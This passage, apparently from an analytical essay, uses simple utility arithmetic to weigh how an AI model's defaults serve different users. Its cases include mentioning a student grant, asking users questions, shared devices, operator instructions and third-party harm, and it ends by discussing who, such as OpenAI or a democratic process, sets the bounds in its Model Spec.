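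Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the revision, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about predicted wishes. If a user might later regret an angry email, the model can say so and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might decide as a decision she has already made. The same caution would apply to a model that predicts, from a mention of a tutor, that a student would rather not read about grants.

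Mowshowitz also contrasts the Model Spec, which he describes as principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Rules make a default easier to predict and criticise. A model that relies on character may cope better with situations that no rule covers, but outsiders will find it harder to predict how it will respond to an unknown user.

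Publishing a default does not ensure that models follow it. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the document, partly because training lags behind revisions and partly because models generalise in ways OpenAI did not intend. The option to change a default also helps only people who know the default exists.

### Giving several views or asking

An assistant can sometimes serve several kinds of user in one reply instead of choosing between them. Suppose that adding one line about the grant, beginning "if your family's income is low", makes the reply only 0.1 units worse for a well-off student and still gives a poor student the full 10. The threshold for mentioning the grant then falls from 1/11 to 1/101, so the assistant should include the line even for students with tutors. For 1,000 students, this yields a total of 1,920 units, compared with 1,380 when the assistant uses the tutor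 cue to guess income and 2,000 if it could identify every poor student perfectly.

Combining answers works less well when each dilutes the other. Suppose 60% of bereaved users want the faith answer and 40% the secular one, and each person values their preferred answer at 10 and the other at 0. Giving everyone the faith answer yields an average utility of 6, so a reply with both does better only if users value it above 6 on average. It may fall short of that if grieving users want only one kind of comfort.

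The developer also has to decide which views to include. Freedman describes Overton pluralism, the aim of covering the full range of reasonable viewpoints, but somebody must judge what is reasonable. Constantin reports that OpenAI's models may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. When a model acts instead of answering, it often cannot offer several options, since it must either send an email or not, for example.

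Asking the user avoids some of these problems. If the assistant learned for certain whether a student was poor, it could average 10p units. Without asking, its best default is worth 11p − 1 when p is above 1/11, and 0 otherwise. The value of asking is therefore the smaller of 10p and 1 − p, and a question is worth asking if it annoys people by less than that. The value is 0.8 units at the base rate and 0.5 for students with tutors, and it peaks at 0.91 when p is 1/11.

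KIberblick reports a similar approach in OpenAI's revised rules, under which models should state their assumption or ask when a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed.

The people who decline to answer are not a random sample. If 20% of students are poor, and 40% of poor students and 10% of well-off ones decline to state their income, then half of those who decline are poor. The assistant should therefore mention the grant to everyone who declines. It could also avoid the problem by asking whether the student wants information about aid for low-income families. The answer would reveal less about the student and be closer to what the assistant needs to know.

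### Shared devices, operators and third parties

A laptop in a school library holds the history of whoever used it last. Suppose that person mentioned a tutor, so p is 5% if the same student is still there and 20% if somebody new has sat down. If h is the chance that it is the same student, then

p = 0.05h + 0.2(1 − h).

This stays above 1/11 as long as h is below about 73%, so the assistant should ignore the tutor unless it is fairly sure who is typing. A personal reward could make things worse, since the assistant would confidently apply one student's tastes to another.

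A stored profile on a shared device can also expose its owner. KIberblick gives the example of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. A draft to her colleagues must not reveal this. If her flatmate borrows the laptop, even a private reply could reveal it. A generic default avoids both problems, and so does asking who is there before using anything sensitive.

Many people reach a model through an operator, a company or charity that builds a product on the model. Operators often know their users better than the model's developer does. If 60% of a charity's students are poor, the charity can tell the assistant to discuss grants in every conversation, and a jury drawn from those students would probably approve. The original raters' preferences matter little in that case.

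An operator's knowledge of its users is a good reason to change the default, but operators may also want to change it for profit, which is not a good reason. A company that sells student loans, for example, might instruct the assistant never to mention grants. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. KIberblick adds that a preference the model has inferred may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. A guess that a student is poor would therefore not override the lender's instruction. To protect poor students, OpenAI would have to set a boundary that stops operators from hiding grants.

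The third case is a user whose preference harms somebody else, like the earlier user who wants a message that demeans a colleague. Suppose she gains 3 units from the message and the colleague loses 5. Writing the message scores higher than refusing under a reward that fits her preferences perfectly, and also under an average over all users like her. Refusing scores higher only under a rule that counts the colleague's loss. Asking the user doesn't help, because she has already made her wishes clear.

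Gârbacea's test works well for this example, since content that harms third parties falls in her universal category. Milder effects are harder to classify. A tenant's complaint may cost a landlord money, and an honest reference may keep an applicant from getting a job, yet an assistant should usually help with both. If every effect on others made a behaviour universal, developers could personalize little beyond layout. The developer also needs a standard for which harms are wrongful, and can't derive it from users' preferences or the size of the loss.

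Juries could in principle include people who might receive such messages, but their votes would matter only if they had enough seats. A developer would also have to foresee whom each kind of request affects. A fixed rule against demeaning content is cruder, but it does not depend on who is on the jury.

### Who may set the bounds

OpenAI argues that models should follow a chain of command instead of deciding for themselves which instructions are good for society, because training them to decide would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also says that greater intelligence does not settle how to trade values off against each other, so people need a public document they can debate and revise. These are reasons to write the bounds down, but they don't show that OpenAI should be the one to write them.

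Within the company, anyone can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. These stakeholders come from functions inside the company, such as research, safety and law, whereas Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholders" to mean everyone the system affects.

OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes to its Model Spec, and Constantin reports that the company is asking people where they disagree with the latest revision. For an earlier version, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies, according to *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior*. A random sample of that size can estimate public support for a rule to within about three percentage points, so the number of people matters less than how OpenAI chose them, which questions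 it asked and whether it had to act on the answers.

In an earlier commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that whoever holds the highest level of authority can change all the other rules. Publishing the rules offers some protection, since people can catch the company breaking or rewriting them, but it gives those affected no power to stop a change.

Gârbacea proposes that transparent deliberation and contestable procedures should set the bounds, as legal systems make rules for people who disagree about values. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to decide how much weight each group gets, so that developers cannot use technical arguments to override what people have asked for. Where the public lacks the expertise to take part directly, advocacy groups or regulators might represent it.

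Somebody would still have to choose the council's members and its voting rule. Legislatures and courts have the same problem, and people accept their decisions partly because they can challenge those decisions and replace the people who made them. Users of an AI system can at least change a default or switch to a competitor, but the demeaned colleague can do neither, so the case for public control is strongest for the bounds that protect third parties.

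Rater pools cannot supply this authority, even after statistical correction. If 5% of raters are poor but 20% of users are, a developer can count each poor rater's judgements 4.75 times as heavily as a well-off rater's. This corrects the imbalance if the poor people who took the job want the same things as those who did not. But the developer still chose the raters, wrote their instructions and can discard their answers. The raters were also asked to judge replies, not to say how much a poor student's chance of going to college should count against a well-off student's minor irritation.
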